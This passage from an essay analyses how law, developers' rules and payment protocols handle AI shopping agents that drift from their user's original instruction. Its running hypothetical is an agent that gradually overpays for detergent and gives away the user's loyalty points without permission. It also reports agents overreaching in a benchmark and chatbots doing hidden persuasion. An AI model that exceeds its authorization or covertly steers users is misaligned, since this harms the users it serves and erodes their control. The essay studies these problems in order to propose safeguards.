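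This could change, since the Restatement's comment applies only "at present". Kolt lists scholars who think that software doing a human agent's job should fall under the same rules. Some have suggested that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also cites, objects that agency law would fail where people most need it. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so a person harmed by an AI agent acting outside that authority might have nobody to sue.

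The choice also matters to the shopper. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. If her software were a legal agent, she could use the second argument to get her points back. The store could reply that the software had apparent, or ostensible, authority because she made it look authorized by giving it access to her account. If the software is only her instrument, the donation looks more like her own act, done with a faulty tool, and any complaint would be against the company that supplied it.

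Companies that use AI to deal with customers are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a discount. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. It is less clear who is liable when an autonomous agent does something its user neither wanted nor foresaw. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who runs a company with AI agents, and notes that it could be hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents do.

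The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for detergent.

These arguments mostly concern the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticizes the literature for neglecting civil-law systems, religious law and customary law.

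### Contracts and payments

American law makes it easy for software to create a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every state, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew of the programs' actions or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. India's Information Technology Act also recognizes contracts formed electronically.

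These laws cover whether a purchase can be valid, but not whether the user wanted it. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, but that provision doesn't cover mistakes their own agents make.

Payment law addresses the detergent problem more directly. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a preauthorized recurring payment will differ from the previous payment or from the authorized amount, the customer is entitled to written notice at least ten days ahead. The company may let the customer choose to be notified only when a payment falls outside a fixed range, or only when it differs from the most recent payment by more than an agreed amount.

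These are the two reference points from the detergent example. With a fixed range of $9.50 to $10.50, the shopper would have received a notice in April. With a threshold of $1 above the last payment, she would have received none all year, because the price rose in steps of 70, 80 and 90 cents. The regulation accepts either method. It covers only payments that recur at substantially regular intervals, so it probably doesn't apply to purchases by an agent that decides for itself when and what to buy. It doesn't cover credit cards.

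### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has the most developed rules on how far a permission extends. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use it in a way incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely the new use relates to the original purpose, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. An incompatible use needs fresh consent or a basis in legislation.

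Consent must be specific, informed and given by a clear action when a company relies on it. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must be able to prove that it had consent.

That is close to what the shopper needs, but it covers her data and not her money. If the company behind her agent used her order history for advertising, it would have to show that this was compatible with filling her orders, or ask for her consent. No comparable test applies when the agent uses the same history to decide that it may give away her points. Companies also don't always need consent, because they can process data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the user. In that case she has no consent to withdraw, though she can still end the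 contract.

A broad purpose could also weaken the test, since "acting on your behalf" would cover nearly anything. In 2013 guidance, the EU's data-protection authorities said that vague purposes such as "improving users' experience" usually aren't specific enough, and the same reasoning should apply here.

### Manipulation and transparency

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a system materially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend to distort behavior, as long as the system used one of these techniques.

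The detergent case fails nearly every part of this test. The agent deceived nobody, and $2.90 is not significant harm. The chatbots in the experiments on hidden persuasion used techniques closer to those the test covers, but a one-point shift in opinion about economic policy would hardly count as significant harm either. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or poverty. The act's preamble mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time" in connection with that ban, so a slow series of small losses isn't automatically outside the law, though the total still has to be significant.

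The act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The shopper already knows she is dealing with one, and the rule doesn't require anyone to tell her how its choices have changed.

### Consumer law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in Britain. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

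The CMA gives one example of a service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Someone with suitable experience should review the agent's work regularly, and if the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match what customers asked for, the business should fix the problem quickly.

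A company running the shopper's agent could reasonably apply this guidance to her detergent, because a $12.90 refill arguably doesn't match her criteria. But a reviewer would have to compare the refill with her January instruction to notice the mismatch. The guidance calls for checks on whether an agent is "behaving as intended" but doesn't specify what to compare its behavior with. A reviewer who looked only at her recent orders would see the agent behaving as it had all autumn.

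American consumer law is less specific. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated advertising, not agents that served someone other than their users. Its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing commercial connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. In theory, the guidelines should apply to shopping agents, but it isn't clear whether anyone will enforce them that way.

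### Turning companies into fiduciaries

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, as a lawyer does for a client. In the Stanford brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress pass a law giving that status to the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. They don't expect courts to impose the duty on their own, because an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They also don't want to put the duty on the software, because it has no assets to pay a judgment.

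The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and stop it from steering users toward their own products in ways that materially harm them. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also have to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

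Congress has not adopted any of this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the detriment of users, but it was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August 2026.

The first objection to the plan is that each required approval uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A legal duty would also require lawyers, records and insurance, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that approvals would cover only severe and hard-to-reverse actions, and that the law should start with health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. That seems a fair answer on approvals, but it leaves open who would bear the duty for open-source agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw.

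Companies also have duties to their shareholders, which can conflict with loyalty to users. The brief argues that doctors and financial advisers already balance such conflicts. The comparison works less well for a store that runs its own shopping agent, because the store has an interest in every order the agent places. Kolt wants AI agents to serve broader social interests as well as their users, because the agents' actions affect other people. An agent loyal only to its user would have no reason to consider the stranger it removed from the waiting list for a gym class.

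A duty to serve someone's "best interests" could also become paternalistic. A company might decide that the shopper would be better off with or without greener detergent, whatever she had asked for. In the voting experiment, AI trustees that judged voters' interests moved toward the models' own opinions. Agency law reduces this risk by giving the principal control, and the brief limits the duty to the task the user has delegated. A statute could go further by treating the user's instructions as the first evidence of her interests and requiring a company to ask her before departing from them for her own good.

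Even a perfect version of this law would miss most gradual drift. The first two duties would remove a commercial reason for choosing expensive refills, and the fourth might protect someone's savings, but a detergent order would not count as high-stakes. The brief also proposes that companies report incidents to the FTC when an agent departs from its instructions in a "major and harmful" way, but drift rarely has a single step that would qualify. Genasci Smith and colleagues recognize the related problem that private lawsuits would not be enough to stop disloyal choices, because users can't see these choices and they usually cost each user little.

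### What the developers require of their models

The companies that train the models have written rules that address drift more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agreed scope to include a time or condition at which the work stops unless the user extends it. The 24-hour deadline in the company's example of a trip to London was one such limit. A standing instruction to buy sustainable products would also need a limit, and on reaching it the agent would have to check with the shopper before continuing.

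Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Its standards for professional conduct include staying within what Claude has been asked and authorized to do. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without constant interruptions, such as making its choices clear and reversible, but it should be especially careful just before a destructive step.

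An agent that can't reach its user can sensibly guess what she would prohibit. This is riskier after a year of drift, because the agent has to base the guess on its profile of her, and the shopper's profile favored the donation. A fixed stopping time doesn't depend on the profile, but it gives no protection before it arrives, while an agent with good judgment might have stopped at the points.

Neither document gives users an enforceable right, and models don't always follow the rules their developers write. Agents running on both companies' models overreached in AuthorizationBench.

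### Limits in a signed mandate

A payment system can enforce some limits without relying on the model. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with mandates, which are digital records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. Changing a mandate afterward invalidates the signature.

In the September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who is present when the agent buys something signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, without her, signs an intent mandate. It describes what she wants and can name the permitted merchants and products, require that purchases be refundable, and set an expiry date. When the agent finds a match, it uses the intent mandate as proof that it may complete the order. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the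 user was present. If the user later disputes the charge, the parties can compare what she signed with what the agent bought.

If the shopper had signed an intent mandate in January for certified detergent at up to $10.50, the $11.20 order in April would have failed the check, regardless of what the agent had paid before. A mandate covering only purchases from the store wouldn't have authorized the donation either, though the protocol deals with payments and might not check a transfer of loyalty points at all.

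The protection depends on what she signs. In the protocol's design, the agent writes the description of her intent and she confirms it, so the description can leave out one of her conditions. A merchant's software also can't check the condition "when the price difference is small". If the mandate she signs is too broad, it works against her because it proves that she agreed, much as choosing "Always" did in the Muse case.

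Repeated mandates can bring the drift back. If the agent drafts a new one every quarter, with a ceiling 5 percent above the last price, and she signs each without much thought, every purchase will be within a valid limit. Twelve such mandates would allow the same 80 percent premium as before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how software decides what an agent may do, and identifies a related problem, limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions, as one of two main unsolved problems in the field. The other is enforcing limits while the agent is running.

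### What a rule against gradual drift would need

A rule against drift would first have to require a record of the user's original instruction in her own words, with its date and any later changes she made. A summary may omit the limit that matters, and a list of past orders shows only what the agent did.

The agent would then have to disclose the total change since that instruction, not only the change since the last order. For the shopper, this could be one line on a receipt with the current price, the price of the ordinary product and the difference over the year. The receipt would also settle much of the legal argument about her silence, because she could hardly claim afterward she didn't know.

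Disclosing a running total works for prices, but it would not have shown that the agent had moved from choosing detergent to choosing parent companies, or from buying things to giving them away. For such changes in the kind of action, the rule would have to require renewed consent, with a test like the GDPR's for a new use of data. The company would ask how closely the new action relates to what the user permitted and how it could affect her.

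Finally, permissions would have to expire. The first three requirements depend on the software detecting that something has changed, and expiry covers the changes it fails to detect.

| Requirement | Law in force | Developers' rules and payment protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original instruction | Partly: under the GDPR, companies that rely on consent must be able to prove it | Partly: a mandate keeps the signed limits and a description the agent wrote |
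| Disclose the total change | Rarely: Regulation E requires notice of changed amounts for some recurring bank payments, and allows comparison with the last one | Not required |
| Ask again before a new kind of action | For data only: the GDPR restricts incompatible new uses | Yes in OpenAI's rules; Anthropic's require staying within scope |
| Let permissions expire | Rarely: in the EU, apps that read bank accounts need fresh authentication at least every 180 days | Yes in OpenAI's rules and in intent mandates |

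No law in the table requires all four for a shopping agent. Disclosure of the total change has the least legal support, although it is probably the easiest to provide. The CMA's guidance might indirectly require some of this disclosure if leaving out the premium misled customers.

If permission expires, there has to be a default for users who ignore the notice. Subscriptions usually continue in that case, which is convenient for the company and for many customers. If a drifting agent did the same, the user's silence would again count as permission, this time for another year. The GDPR's approach to consent suggests the opposite default. If the shopper didn't answer in December, the agent could keep ordering detergent so that she didn't run out, but it would go back to the $10.50 one she saw in January.
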